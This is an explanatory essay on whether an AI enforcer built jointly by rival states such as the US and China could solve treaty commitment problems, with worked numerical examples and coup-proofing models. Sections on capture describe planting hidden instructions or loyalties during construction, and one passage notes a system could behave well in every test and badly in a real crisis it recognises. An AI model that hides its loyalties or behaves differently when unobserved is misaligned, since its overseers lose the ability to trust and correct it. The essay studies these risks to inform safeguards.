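# AI enforcers jointly controlled by rival states, and who guards them

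## Why rival states cannot bind themselves, and what a joint enforcer would do

A joint enforcer is an AI system that rival states would build and oversee together, able to detect breaches of an agreement between them and punish those breaches by force. No such system exists. The idea comes from a debate about arms control and advanced AI. The United States and China, for example, might each want the other to stop racing towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at almost everything), or to keep some class of weapon below an agreed number. A signed agreement would do little to bind them, because whichever state gained the advantage could break it, and both governments would know this before signing.

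Political scientists call this a commitment problem: a deal that both sides prefer to fighting fails because one side will later have the power and the motive to break it. The limits in such a deal are its restraint terms, and the states that accept them are its signatories. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) gives an example of possible restraint terms for AI. The United States and China would lead a coalition that caps the computation anyone may use to train an AI system and tracks AI chips to check compliance. Verification is a key part of the draft because the parties do not trust each other.

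Verification lets a signatory find out that the other has cheated, but it does not by itself make cheating a bad idea. A joint enforcer would have to do that. The dispute is over whether it could, or whether the rivals would instead compete for control of the enforcer.

### Why states fight when both would prefer a deal

War destroys things, so before any war there is some division of the stakes that would leave both sides better off than fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked what stops sensible governments from agreeing on that division, and two of his answers have shaped the field since. The first is that states have private information about their own strength and resolve, and good reason to bluff, so they can misjudge each other and miss the deal. The second is the commitment problem, in which both sides can see the deal but cannot rely on it because nobody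 can make them keep it.

Fearon illustrates this problem with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than face a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise to keep the peace. Repeated dealings give people a reason to keep many ordinary agreements, but they don't help here because the victim of the first betrayal may not survive to retaliate.

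The version of the commitment problem that matters most for arms and AI arises when one state is growing stronger relative to its rival. The rising state would gladly promise to be moderate later in exchange for being left alone now, but both sides can foresee that once it is stronger, it can demand more and its rival will have to give way. So the declining state may attack while its odds are still good. Fearon stresses that it may do so even if it doesn't expect an invasion, because it fears the peace it would have to accept after its rival has grown. The argument doesn't require greed or suspicion, since the promise is worthless even when each side fully understands the other's motives.

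Fearon illustrates this with 1914. German leaders worried about the growth of Russian military power, and Austria worried about what a stronger Russia would do in the Balkans. Russia might have wished to promise restraint there, but the promise was so obviously unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, and Fearon thinks their fear of Russian growth made them more willing to risk war. He does not claim that it caused the war.

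Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, extends the idea to disputes that look hopeless because the prize, such as a holy site or a throne, cannot be divided. He argues that the two sides could avoid the destruction of war by drawing lots, with the same odds that a war would give them. They don't because the loser can refuse to hand the prize over. He compares the draw to a firm taking a contract dispute to arbitration instead of court. Arbitration is cheaper, so both parties should prefer it, provided the loser cannot ignore the ruling.

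### An example in numbers

This example uses invented figures. Two states, one of them declining, dispute a prize that yields 1 a year for 11 years. If they fight this year, the declining state has a 60% chance of winning. From next year, its chance is 30%. The winner takes all the remaining yield, and each side suffers a one-time loss of 1 from the war. Both states value future yields as much as present ones.

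| | Declining state | Rising state |
|---|---|---|
| War this year (11 years of yield left) | 0.6 × 11 − 1 = 5.6 | 0.4 × 11 − 1 = 3.4 |
| War next year (10 years left) | 0.3 × 10 − 1 = 2 | 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6 |
| Best peace the declining state can count on | 1 + 4 = 5 | 6 |
| A deal that somebody enforces | 6 | 5 |

Fighting now is worth 5.6 to the declining state and 3.4 to the rising state. Both would do better with any deal that gives the declining state more than 5.6 but less than 7.6, since the rising state would then get more than 3.4.

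None of these deals survives the first year. In year two the rising state can secure 6 of the remaining 10 by fighting, so it will not settle for less than 6, and the declining state can hope for at most 4. The most the rising state can offer while it is still weak is the whole of the first year's yield, which brings the declining state's total to 5. That is less than the 5.6 it can expect from fighting in the first year, so it fights, and both states end up worse off.

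Even the 4 is optimistic. In Fearon's model, the rising state makes the demands and the declining state can only accept or go to war. The rising state could therefore push it down to its war value of 2, for a total of 3. To get the full 4, the declining state would have to convince its rival that it would go to war over anything less. That is a second promise nobody has reason to believe, since war would be worth only 2 to it at that point. Even if the rising state did believe it, the declining state would still get a total of 5.

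Powell's general rule is that bargaining breaks down when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than what the two sides together save by not fighting. In the example, the rising state's war value climbs from 3.4 to 6, a shift of 2.6, while the two sides save 2, one unit each. The difference of 0.6 is the amount by which 5 falls short of 5.6.

The rule also shows why restraint terms appeal to people. Suppose a cap on weapons slowed the rising state enough that the declining state's chances of winning a war fell only to 40%. War in year two would then be worth 5 to the rising state. The declining state could hope for 5 from the last ten years plus 1 from the first, and this total of 6 is more than the 5.6 it could expect from war in year one. Fearon notes that a rising state can have an interest in limiting its own growth for this reason. But a cap is one more promise, and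 the rising state would have to keep it despite benefiting from breaking it.

Suppose an outside power can hold the rising state to its word. The deal gives the declining state all of the first year's yield and half of every later year's, for a total of 6, and gives the rising state 5. Both prefer this to war. In year two, the rising state still has 5 to come under the deal, but it could get 8 by breaking the deal and leaving its rival only 2, a gain of 3. An outside power that catches every breach therefore has to threaten a loss greater than 3, and one that catches half of them has to threaten a loss greater than 6. If the rising state believes the threat, the outside power never has to carry it out.

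The outside power does not have to be perfectly reliable. Suppose the declining state expects to get 2 over the last ten years if enforcement fails. It will then accept the deal worth 6 if it is at least about 87% sure that enforcement will hold. For a deal worth 7, it needs to be only 65% sure. Better terms can therefore make up for a less reliable enforcer, up to a point, and one that both states partly trust might still be enough.

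Powell describes another route to war, which doesn't require any shift in power. Deterring a rival costs money every year, and a state may come to think that a single war would be cheaper than arming forever. In 1953, President Eisenhower wrote to his Secretary of State that the expense of staying ready to retaliate against the Soviet Union might, if it went on indefinitely, "drive us to war" or into dictatorship. An enforcer that let both sides arm less could help with this problem too.

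### Why advanced AI makes the problem worse

Powell's rule depends on the shift in power being large and fast, and several writers expect advanced AI to produce such a shift. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider a scenario in which the United States gets powerful AI well before anyone else and with it a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning it could get its way in every field indefinitely. They ask how it could convince its rivals beforehand that it would leave them alone.

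The usual ways of making a promise credible in diplomacy work poorly here. A government can stake its reputation on its word, but a state with a permanent advantage may not need other states later. A government can also put money at risk, but if AI brings enormous economic growth, a sum that looks crushing today could be trivial by the time the promise falls due. Even a sincere government may be out of office when the power arrives, or may want different things once it has that power. Fearon's model holds motives fixed, so this last problem adds to the one he describes.

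It is unclear how likely all this is. Patell and Guest call the capabilities speculative and report that analysts disagree widely about the chance of a preventive war. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay that applies Fearon to the AI race, puts the chance that a country which alone develops superintelligence would then gain a decisive advantage above 50%, but that is one writer's estimate. Rivals need much less reassurance to hold back from war if they doubt that such an advantage is possible or that the leader would abuse it. The case for a joint enforcer is strongest if AI shifts power quickly and permanently, and weaker if the lead turns out to be small or temporary.

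One answer is that states can punish violations themselves. *The Closing Window* (2026) accepts that a restraint regime for AI probably needs credible deterrence, in extreme cases by military force, and expects that leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI development would be worried enough to carry out their threats against others. That may well be right while the parties are near equals, but in the example, the declining state's threat to fight is weakest in the years when it is needed.

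### What a joint enforcer would have to do

Fearon's declining state lacks "some third party capable of guaranteeing agreements". *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes the same problem for AI. Ideally, a trusted outsider would inspect each side's AI work, report only whether it complied, and even enforce the rules, but an outsider that all the major powers would trust with that authority is extremely hard to find or create. The report proposes building these functions into the AI chips themselves. A joint enforcer would be a more ambitious way to fill the same role, and its supporters argue that an AI system could stick to fixed rules more reliably than any human institution.

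A joint enforcer has to detect breaches, judge them and punish them. Detection means finding, for instance, a training run in an undeclared data centre. Judgment means deciding unclear cases, such as whether a state that trains two systems, each just under the cap, and then combines them has done one run over the limit. Punishment takes force or some other means of making the state lose more from a breach than it gains. A system that detects every breach and rules fairly would not help the states in the example unless it could also impose a loss of more than 3.

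The most concrete proposal is *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, an essay by a researcher who works on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what their builders intend. It imagines an artificial superintelligence (ASI) at the centre of a treaty between the United States and China, with the narrow task of keeping the peace. If Russia prepared to invade Poland, the system would warn Russia that the invasion could not succeed, and if Russia went ahead, it would destroy the weapons without injuring people. It would also stop anyone from building a rival system that could overpower it. The essay assumes that people have basically solved alignment, which they have not.

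Joint control can mean joint design, joint custody or joint orders, and a proposal may offer one without the others. Joint design means that the signatories write the enforcer's rules together and can check that the finished system follows them. In the night-watchman essay, the major powers first agree on a document setting out the system's duties, then watch the build closely enough to be sure that nobody has planted a hidden instruction in it. Joint custody means that no signatory acting alone can get at the computers, the weapons or the file of the system's trained parameters. Joint orders means that the enforcer starts, stops or changes only when a set number of parties, called the quorum, agree.

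If two states must both approve every strike, the one that has broken the treaty will veto its own punishment. The night-watchman essay avoids this by having the signatories give their orders once, in advance. The system then acts on its own, and changing its duties takes a consensus of the major powers. This makes the enforcer effective, but a state that comes to regret the treaty cannot easily call it off. In the essay's fallback, an American system watches China and a Chinese system watches the United States. This gives up joint control, because each state would own the force pointed at the other, much as it does now.

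A shared monitor is a jointly run system that detects and reports breaches but, unlike a joint enforcer, has no force of its own. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) likewise lists enforcement as a part of an agreement separate from verification, which it defines as a way of giving one party more confidence that the other is following the rules. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, which is about bargaining between AI systems, not states, expects a central overseer that only verifies to be easier to accept than one that punishes. It also gives the basic reason to build the overseer jointly, which is that if several parties of similar ability take part, each can be fairly confident that no other has secretly biased it.

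In the 11-year example, a shared monitor would change nothing, because the rising state breaks its word openly by demanding more. Monitoring helps when the breach is hidden and comes early. If the rising state could grow strong only by secretly exceeding a cap, a report in year one would reach the declining state while it still had a 60% chance of winning, and the prospect of that report might deter the rising state from exceeding the cap.

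An enforcer would also work in the open case, but it must be strong enough to overpower any signatory, which makes it worth seizing. In the example, a rising state that switched the enforcer off in year two would gain 3. A state that took it over, and could turn its force on the other side, might keep all ten remaining years of the prize instead of the five the deal allows. Such capture, in which one party gains control of the enforcer openly or in secret, brings a larger gain than simply breaking the treaty. A declining state that can foresee capture must again decide in year one whether to fight while it can. Supporters of a joint enforcer think careful design can prevent capture. Critics doubt it, and some of them would have the rivals share the monitor but keep their weapons at home.

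## The case that a jointly built AI would let rivals commit

Inside a country, strangers can sign contracts with each other because the state will punish whoever breaks them. Supporters of a jointly built AI enforcer argue that it could do something similar for rival powers. Some states have created a shared enforcer, as the American states did when they formed a federal government, but rival great powers never have.

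A force strong enough to hold the United States and China to a treaty would need people to run it, and whoever won those people over would control both countries. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?*, a 2026 essay from the research organisation Forethought, argues that AI might change this. The two countries could create an impartial military with enough force to deter either from breaking a deal, and put AI systems in command that can only enforce the terms and keep order. Because the two sides would design these systems together, they could in principle check the systems' motives and protect the systems from tampering.

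Such an enforcer might also help with private information, the other cause of war that Fearon identified. A state that reveals a secret weapon to prove its strength also shows its rival how to counter it, so states keep such weapons secret. An AI system could examine both arsenals, estimate how a war would go, and tell the two governments only which division of the stakes fits that estimate. A human mediator could do the same but would remember the secrets, whereas the governments could delete the copy of the AI that had seen them.

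Each state could instead use AI to bind itself. It could hand retaliation over to a system that would strike back even when the state's leaders no longer saw any point in it, or install a system that would damage its own country if the country broke the deal. Forethought considers both options and finds that in each case the rival would struggle to verify what the system would really do. Building one system together is meant to fix this, since both sides could watch it being built.

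### Why an AI might keep to a treaty better than people would

The officials who run a treaty organisation have ambitions of their own, and when they retire, their successors may see the job differently. Its soldiers may side with their home country in a crisis. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) argues that an institution could avoid these problems if AI systems did all the work it needs to survive. The paper assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person, but not superintelligence. It gives enforcing a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction as an example of a goal that such an institution might keep.

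The institution's goals would be stored as digital data. Error-correcting codes, which add redundant information so that a computer can detect and repair damage, make accidental changes extremely unlikely even over millions of years. If copies were kept in many places, only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate act could destroy them all.

The data could also hold much more than a written treaty does. The people who wrote the Bible did not record enough of their views for us to tell what they would think of a new technology. But an AI system could talk at length with a treaty's negotiators about how the terms should apply to difficult cases. If a state later trained two AI systems just under the cap and combined them, the data might already include the negotiators' views on that trick, or enough for the enforcer to make a good guess.

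An enforcer has to keep learning after it is deployed. One that polices AI training will encounter chips and training methods that did not exist when the states signed the treaty. In people, values seem to be closely connected to habits and knowledge, so experience can change them. If AI systems are similar, an enforcer's goals could drift even if its files are stored perfectly. Forethought suggests several ways to prevent this.

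The simplest way to limit drift is to reset a system often to a state that its operators have tested thoroughly. For an important or unfamiliar decision, the institution could start a fresh copy with the original goals and tell it only what it needs to judge the case. How the institution summarises the facts could still sway the verdict, so it could brief several copies differently and have them discuss the case. When a job requires a system to build up long experience, less experienced copies could supervise that system and keep retesting it. They might not be able to judge every decision it makes, but they could stop a catastrophic one.

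Majority votes reduce random errors. For example, if each copy misjudged 1% of cases and the copies' mistakes were unrelated, a majority of three copies would be wrong in about 3 of every 10,000 cases, and a majority of five in about 1 of every 100,000. If the mistakes came from a fault that all the copies share, the error rate would stay at 1% however many copies voted.

Testing means putting copies of the system in simulated crises and watching what they do. The testers would be at least as capable as the system, so they should notice any flaw that might reveal a simulation as a test. But some situations are too large or too long to simulate, and a system that could recognise one might behave well in every test and badly when it happened. For a joint enforcer, a war between the states that built it could be such a situation. The paper proposes supervising the system closely whenever something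 unprecedented happens and inspecting its internal computations for signs of what it intends. It judges it more likely than not that an institution willing to pay for this could eventually build AI that is transparent enough.

All of this depends on developers solving alignment, but Forethought thinks a lasting institution would require solving only an easier version of the problem. Its AI systems would not have to be much more capable than people, and small errors would be tolerable. A system that prevents the use of weapons of mass destruction could judge some borderline cases differently from its makers, as long as it stopped the flagrant ones. The institution could also use slow and expensive safety methods, because it would be powerful enough to stop anyone else from running more capable but less safe systems. Until the signatories had handed over enough power, though, the enforcer would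 have to compete with the best systems they had kept.

The paper also claims that such an institution could pursue its goals for at least millions of years, and perhaps trillions, if most of the world's economic and military power stood behind its creation and it received the means to defend itself. It would have enough loyal AI systems to watch anyone who might threaten it, and no local disaster could wipe out its copies. The main doubt the paper raises about the institution's ability to fend off attackers is cybersecurity, since a hack that would do limited damage in a divided world might be disastrous in one with centralised power.

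Forethought considers the arguments about storage and resisting attack solid, and the argument about keeping AI systems faithful less certain. It does not claim that such an institution is likely, that people would want one, or that anyone could build it as soon as AGI arrived. The paper also assumes the agreement that rival states find so hard to reach, though it calls coordination a much bigger obstacle than cost. It suggests, speculatively, that parties who disagree could design AI systems around a compromise and arm them to enforce it, which could provide "a solution to commitment problems". The paper therefore gives good reasons to think that an enforcer could last once it was in place, but explains much less about how rivals would set one up.

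### Could AI systems make the deal, and would leaders trust them?

A treaty that covers every weapon and every way of cheating may be too hard for diplomats to negotiate, so supporters expect AI systems to work out much of it. Diplomats would then not have to understand every detail. But the AI systems must be able to construct a deal that holds, and the people in charge must trust them enough to accept it.

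Even if a government forbade its AI systems to bargain with a rival's, a leader who wanted a deal could negotiate in person or use a different system. To rule out deals completely, a country would have to bind itself in advance never to make one, which would require the same commitment technology that makes the deals possible.

Supporters argue that a deal is possible even when the two sides want incompatible things, because both should prefer Powell's lottery to a war, and an enforcer could make the loser hand over the prize. The exception is a state that values its rival's losses for their own sake. In the 11-year example, each side loses 1 in a war. If each side counted the other's loss as an equal gain, the two would cancel out and neither side would gain from peace. Supporters think such pure spite is too contrived to matter much, but milder hostility is common and would leave fewer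 deals that both sides prefer to war.

Verification is a harder problem. A system's trained parameters do not by themselves reveal how it will behave, someone could sabotage it during joint training, and any tool for checking it needs checking too. Supporters accept this but point out that the parties need only enough verification, not perfect verification. AI systems could produce evidence that no human institution can, for example by inspecting each other's parameters or jointly training a successor. Anything done on a large scale is also hard to hide. And people have made legal systems and treaties work without being able to look inside each other's minds.

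The argument is that leaders would come to trust AI systems through habit. It is hard to imagine a president today handing weapons to a jointly controlled machine, but if AI systems increasingly run armies and economies, leaders will already depend on them for essential functions. The AI systems a leader already trusts would negotiate the deal, check the enforcer and explain why the deal was better than the alternatives. This is plausible, but the leader would also have to be sure that nobody had tampered with those systems.

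As in the 11-year example, leaders would not need to trust the enforcer completely. How much trust they need depends on their chances without a deal, as two more examples show. In the first, from Forethought's 2026 essay, the United States and China each have a 50% chance of gaining a decisive advantage if they make no deal. The winner would end up with 10,000 units of resources and the loser with 1. Each government values every tenfold increase in resources equally, so going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much as going from 100 to 1,000. The gamble is therefore worth only as much to each government as a guaranteed 100 units, while an even split would give each 5,000.

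The second example extends the first to show how unreliable an enforcer could be and still be worth accepting. Each government expects to be the one left with 1 unit if the enforcer fails. At even odds, an even split is still worth accepting if the government is at least 54% sure that the enforcer will hold.

The trust required of the leading state rises quickly as it pulls ahead. A state with a 90% chance of winning would have to be about 97% sure of the enforcer before it accepted an even split. If its rival offered it 9,000 of the 10,000 units, it would still have to be 91% sure. The weaker state should accept the remaining 1,000 units even if it is only 13% sure. So the leading state, whose agreement is hardest to get, must also trust the enforcer most.

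These figures depend on strong assumptions. If a government only wanted to maximize its expected resources, the gamble would be worth about 5,000 units to it, the same as the even split. Unless the race itself used up resources or was dangerous, the government would have almost no reason to accept a deal or to tolerate an enforcer that might fail. The example also assumes both governments agree on the odds. If each were 95% sure of winning, each would want more than 6,300 of the 10,000 units, and no division could satisfy both. An enforcer that could see each side's secrets and give both governments an honest estimate of the odds would help, but both would have to trust it before they had a deal.

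Failing to reach a deal could be much worse than losing a race. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that there is a significant risk that rivals will attack before one of them develops superintelligence. The worse that prospect looks, the more doubt a government should be willing to accept about an enforcer. Forethought's 2026 essay is tentatively hopeful that the major powers could enforce a deal to share resources. It also notes that enforcement tools could be too strange and untested for leaders to rely on, especially if they need a deal early.

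### From small agreements to comprehensive ones

The rivals could commit in stages, for instance by first letting a jointly built system inspect a few data centres and giving it powers of enforcement only after it had worked for some time. Forethought's 2023 paper gives a reason to expect such arrangements to grow. Once states have paid for central enforcement and ways of checking AI systems, making the arrangement last longer may cost little more. They could build it to last a few decades at first, improve it as they learned, and decide later what to make permanent.

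Supporters also predict that small agreements would grow into comprehensive ones, possibly within a few years. They reason that a state with an acceptable share would rather permanently rule out military force than risk a later challenge from a stronger rival. Each agreement would also give the parties more evidence about whether the enforcer works. The resulting agreement would reflect each side's power when it signed and could last indefinitely, which is a danger if the terms are bad.

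But gradual agreements can fail too. Forethought's 2026 essay discusses deals that expire, such as one covering only the resources that states could use within 20 years. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories did not know how valuable Antarctica's resources would prove to be. A time limit makes a deal easier to sign, but it also gives each side a reason to race for an advantage before the next talks. If one state is much stronger by then, it can demand better terms, and the commitment problem returns. So a small first agreement is likely to grow only if it also limits how far either side can get ahead before the next one.

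### What the argument depends on

The argument holds together only if several questions have favourable answers.

- Would an enforcer built by both sides really be harder to capture than one run by people?
- Does the enforcer need weapons of its own? If reliable detection and the states' own forces were enough, they could avoid creating something so dangerous to lose control of.
- Can the states transfer power to the enforcer without giving one of them a chance to strike first? A state that disarms before the enforcer is ready is in the same position as one that disarms on a promise.
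- Can each side trust the chips, buildings and software that it builds with its rival?
- Can anyone show that the finished AI system will serve the treaty and nobody else? Resets do not help if the original version contains a hidden loyalty, and votes do not help if every copy shares it.
- Who decides what the treaty means when it is unclear, and who can change the enforcer or switch it off? An enforcer that nobody can alter will also keep enforcing a mistake.
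- Will all this be ready in time? AI could shift power between states faster than it helps them to make agreements. One state might then gain a decisive advantage, or its rivals might attack to prevent that, before anyone had an enforcer they could trust.

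## The case that the problem moves to control of the enforcer

Critics of a joint enforcer argue that two rivals who cannot trust each other with a lead in AI would have to trust each other with a machine that gives a similar lead to whoever controls it. The rising state in the 11-year example would need only to take over the enforcer or get rid of it, rather than defeat its rival.

A state could capture the enforcer openly, by storming the buildings that house its computers, or secretly, by stealing the codes that command it, bribing an engineer or planting a hidden instruction during construction. A state might not need control if it could fake evidence well enough to make the enforcer attack an innocent rival.

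The other way to escape the enforcer is a disabling attack, which aims to destroy it or switch it off. The attacker gains less than it would by capturing the enforcer, but breaking a machine is usually easier than controlling it.

An enforcer too weak to punish a signatory is worth attacking, but making it strong enough to do so makes it worth capturing. Schelling's *Strategic Problems of an International Armed Force* (1963) considers such a force in a disarmed world and warns not to expect much success in finding an ideal strategy for it.

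### How strong should the enforcer be?

In this example, which uses invented figures, two signatories each keep a force of 1, the enforcer has a force of 2, and the larger force always wins. A signatory that breaks the treaty and fights the enforcer with only its own force loses. If it first gains control of a quarter of the enforcer, the two sides are equal at 1.5 each, and with any larger share it wins. Each unit it takes narrows the gap by two, because its own side gains a unit and the enforcer loses one. If the other signatory fights alongside the rest of the enforcer, the violator needs more than half of the enforcer to win.

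A larger enforcer raises this bar very little. If the enforcer has a force of 10, the violator needs 45% of it to beat the rest, and the figure never rises above half, however large the enforcer is. But a larger enforcer also increases the reward for capture. A state that captured all of an enforcer with a force of 2 would outnumber its rival by 3 to 1, and with a force of 10, by 11 to 1.

A very small enforcer, one with a force below 1, fails in a different way because either signatory can defeat it without capturing any of it. It can enforce the treaty only if the other signatory fights alongside it, and the states wanted an enforcer because neither could count on the other to do so.

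A larger enforcer is harder to disable. A violator has to destroy half of an enforcer twice its strength to match what is left, but 90% of one ten times its strength. Signatories who mostly fear an attack from outside should therefore want a large enforcer, while those who mostly fear betrayal from inside should want a small one, though rivals have reason to fear both.

In a human army, winning over even a quarter of the force is hard. According to *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015), a study of when armies overthrow governments, coup plotters must prepare in secret, keep one another from backing out, and win over or neutralise the units that know nothing of the plot. A very large and complex army may be harder to turn against its government. This could help explain why the Soviet and Chinese armies stayed out of politics, though McMahon and Slantchev think such cases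 are exceptional.

An AI enforcer may lack this protection. If all its weapons run on copies of one system, an attacker who finds a way to command one copy may be able to command them all. The violator would then go from controlling none of the weapons to controlling all of them, so it would hardly matter whether the threshold was a quarter or a half. The signatories could divide the enforcer into parts with separate software and separate codes, which would make it harder to capture but also slower and clumsier in a crisis.

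### When a state would leave the enforcer alone

A state that could capture the enforcer might still decide not to try. Let *c* be what it gets by complying with the treaty, *W* what it gets from a successful capture, and *L* what it is left with after a failed one. If its chance of success is *p*, an attempt is worth *pW* + (1 − *p*)*L* on average. The state complies as long as this is no more than *c*, which means:

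*p* ≤ (*c* − *L*) / (*W* − *L*)

Suppose the ten years that remain in the 11-year example yield 1 in total. The deal gives each state half, so *c* is 0.5. A state that captured the enforcer could keep everything, so *W* is 1. If a failed attempt would leave a state with 0.1, the state complies as long as its chance of success is at most 44%. If a failed attempt would leave it with 0.4, the limit falls to 17%. The signatories should therefore want harsh punishment for failed captures. After an attempt, however, they may prefer calm to revenge, so the threat is more believable if the enforcer carries it out without asking them.

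A rising state that switched the enforcer off could get 8 of the remaining 10, so *W* is 0.8, and with *L* at 0.1 the limit for a disabling attack is 57%. The reward is smaller than for taking control, so the state needs better odds before it will try, but it may well have them because breaking the enforcer is easier than controlling it.

Secret attempts are the hardest to deter because a state may lose nothing when one fails. If it tries to corrupt the enforcer's software and fails unnoticed, it keeps collecting its half. If the others notice only half of all failed attempts, failure leaves the plotter with 0.3 on average, and the chance of success at which an attempt becomes worthwhile drops from 44% to 29%. If they notice one in ten, it drops to about 7%. A state that fails unnoticed can also try again.

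Fear that the rival will capture the enforcer also lowers a state's limit. A state that sees a 20% chance of this, and expects to be left with nothing if it happens, values compliance at 0.4 instead of 0.5, and its limit falls from 44% to 33%. This makes it more dangerous to its rival, whose limit falls in turn. Two states that would otherwise have left the enforcer alone could then race to seize it.

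The state's chance of success depends on how strong the enforcer is. The table below calculates that chance with a rule from McMahon and Slantchev's model, in which two equally competent sides each have a chance of winning equal to their share of all the forces in the fight. Assuming that the larger force always wins would be too crude here. The other signatory sides with the enforcer, and the violator attacks if its chance of winning is above 44%.

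| Enforcer's force | Violator's chance if it seizes none of the enforcer | Share it must seize to pass 44% | Violator's chance if it seizes the whole enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40% | 22% | 60% |
| 2 | 25% | 39% | 75% |
| 10 | 8% | 43% | 92% |

Raising the enforcer's force from 2 to 10 cuts an open attack's chance of success by two-thirds, but a plotter inside needs to control only a slightly larger share of the enforcer. The penalty for failure also matters. If failure left the violator with 0.4, its limit would be 17%, and it would openly attack an enforcer of 2 without inside help.

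Whether an enforcer solves the commitment problem or only moves it therefore depends on how likely a state is to capture it. Without an enforcer, the rising state could demand 8 of the remaining 10, but with one it has to gamble on capturing the enforcer. If its chance of success is 20%, the gamble is worth 2.8, which is less than the 5 it gets by complying, and the enforcer has solved the problem. If its chance is 50%, the gamble is worth 5.5, and the problem returns. The chance can also change after the states have signed. If one state's hackers improve faster than the enforcer's defences, its rival may again have to choose between acting early and losing later.

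The earlier threshold of 87% assumed that the declining state would still get 2 if enforcement failed. A capture could leave it with nothing, so it would have to be 92% sure that no capture would succeed. It would also have to guess at its rival's chances of capturing the enforcer. Even if the enforcer were secure enough that the rising state would never attack it, the declining state might refuse to sign because it would have no way of knowing that.

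### How governments control their own guardians

Governments have always faced a version of this problem, because the armies that defend them can also overthrow them. Economists and political scientists have modeled it, mostly with a guardian that has ambitions of its own, such as a general. An AI enforcer might have no ambitions, but the states that could capture it do, so the same reasoning can often be applied to a signatory that is able to take control of the enforcer.

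*But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, Hurwicz's Nobel lecture in economics (2007), starts from the Roman poet Juvenal, who thought it pointless to put a wife under guard because nobody could trust the guards. Hurwicz worked on mechanism design, the study of rules that lead self-interested people to a good result. He disagreed with economists who held that such rules enforce themselves if nobody can gain by changing only their own move. He argued that this counts only the moves the rules allow, while people actually play what he called the "true game", which also includes illegal moves. He considered rules successfully enforced when illegal moves in the true game lead to less attractive outcomes than legal ones.

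The compliance condition applies this test to a treaty. Suppose the United States and China agreed on every limit and every penalty, and calculated that neither could gain by exceeding a limit and accepting the penalty. Their calculation would still leave out the option of seizing the system that imposes the penalties.

Hurwicz was more hopeful than Juvenal. Some enforcement needs no guards, such as parking-lot devices that slash the tyres of drivers who leave by the wrong exit. Some guardians are what he called intervenors, people whose ethics rule out corruption and who have the power to discourage it in others. He thought such people existed, though they might be rare. Where officials must win elections, voters can remove those who tolerate corruption.

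An AI enforcer that worked as its designers hoped would be an intervenor in Hurwicz's sense. The societies he describes can only choose intervenors from among their own people, whereas supporters of a joint enforcer are betting that engineers can build one. A treaty between two rivals has no equivalent of his voters, because no electorate covers both countries, and a government that captured the enforcer might be popular at home.

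Governments can also try to buy loyalty. *Quis Custodiet Ipsos Custodes?* (Besley and Robinson, 2010) models a civilian government that decides how strong an army to build, knowing that the army may later stage a coup. According to the summary in Amegashie's *Regime Spoiler or Regime Pawn* (2014), a government that can commit to future wages pays soldiers enough to deter a coup, while one that cannot keeps the army small instead. McMahon and Slantchev object that coups never happen in this model's equilibrium, so it cannot explain why real armies stage them.

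In Besley and Robinson's model, a government has trouble committing to keep paying its army, and soldiers stay loyal only while they expect their wages to continue. Likewise, a signatory stays loyal only while it expects to keep its share of the deal. If the enforcer guarantees that share, the guarantee is only as good as the enforcer's security. The other remedy is to keep the enforcer small, but it may need to be large to punish either of two great powers.

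In McMahon and Slantchev's model, a ruler picks a general and decides how many troops to give him. The general then stays loyal or attempts a coup, and whoever ends up in charge has to face an outside enemy. Suppose there is no outside enemy and ruling the country is worth 1. The general then stays loyal only if his chance of winning a coup is no more than the value of his present position plus the cost of a coup. If his position is worth 0.4 and a coup costs him 0.1, he stays loyal with an army as strong as the ruler's own guards, which gives him a 50% chance. With an army twice that strong, he would win two times out of three, so he would revolt.

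An outside enemy changes this. The stronger general would stay loyal if he knew that after a coup he would have to fight an enemy with a force of more than about 3.3, because he would bear the full burden of the coup and probably not survive to benefit from it. So a government that knows how dangerous its enemy is can always keep its general loyal, though sometimes only by giving him too few troops to defend the country properly.

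The danger arises when the general knows more about the enemy than the ruler does. A ruler who expects a small threat keeps the army weak, which leaves the country exposed if the threat is large. A ruler who expects a large threat arms the general more heavily, and he may turn on her if the threat is small.

If every major power joined the treaty, a state that captured the enforcer would have no outside enemy to worry about, only the forces that the other signatories had kept. Those forces would reduce *W*, since the state would still have to survive retaliation. This is a reason to let signatories keep some weapons, but it works against the aim of disarming them. A state with better access to the enforcer than its partners would also know better than they did how many breaches there were, and could exaggerate the number to argue for a larger enforcer that it hoped to seize.

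McMahon and Slantchev also cite counts of real coups: 260 between 1919 and 2004, nearly 9% of all changes of leader. In dictatorships between 1945 and 2002, coups accounted for more than two-thirds of the changes that broke constitutional rules. These figures are about human soldiers. If Forethought is right that designers could keep an AI enforcer's motives fixed, a coup by the enforcer itself would be less likely than these figures suggest, but a signatory could still capture it.

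A guardian can also betray its ruler by doing nothing. Paine, in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, points out that soldiers who never attempt a coup can still let a popular uprising succeed. In Amegashie's example, the Egyptian army chose not to use force against the protesters in 2011, and President Mubarak eventually had to step down. Likewise, a state that wanted to break a treaty would only need the enforcer to overlook a hidden data centre or hesitate for a few days. A small change in how the enforcer weighed evidence could cause either, and anyone who found the change might take it for an honest mistake.

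Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2020), in *Sustaining Cooperation*, ask why an enforcer would go to the trouble of punishing anyone. In their model, producers can put effort into a common benefit. An enforcer shares in the benefit and can punish those who shirk, but punishing also takes effort. When punishment is effective enough, the best arrangement is for the enforcer to punish a shirker once, after which everyone goes back to cooperating. The enforcer does so because, if it fails to punish, all the producers stop cooperating for good and it loses its share of the benefit.

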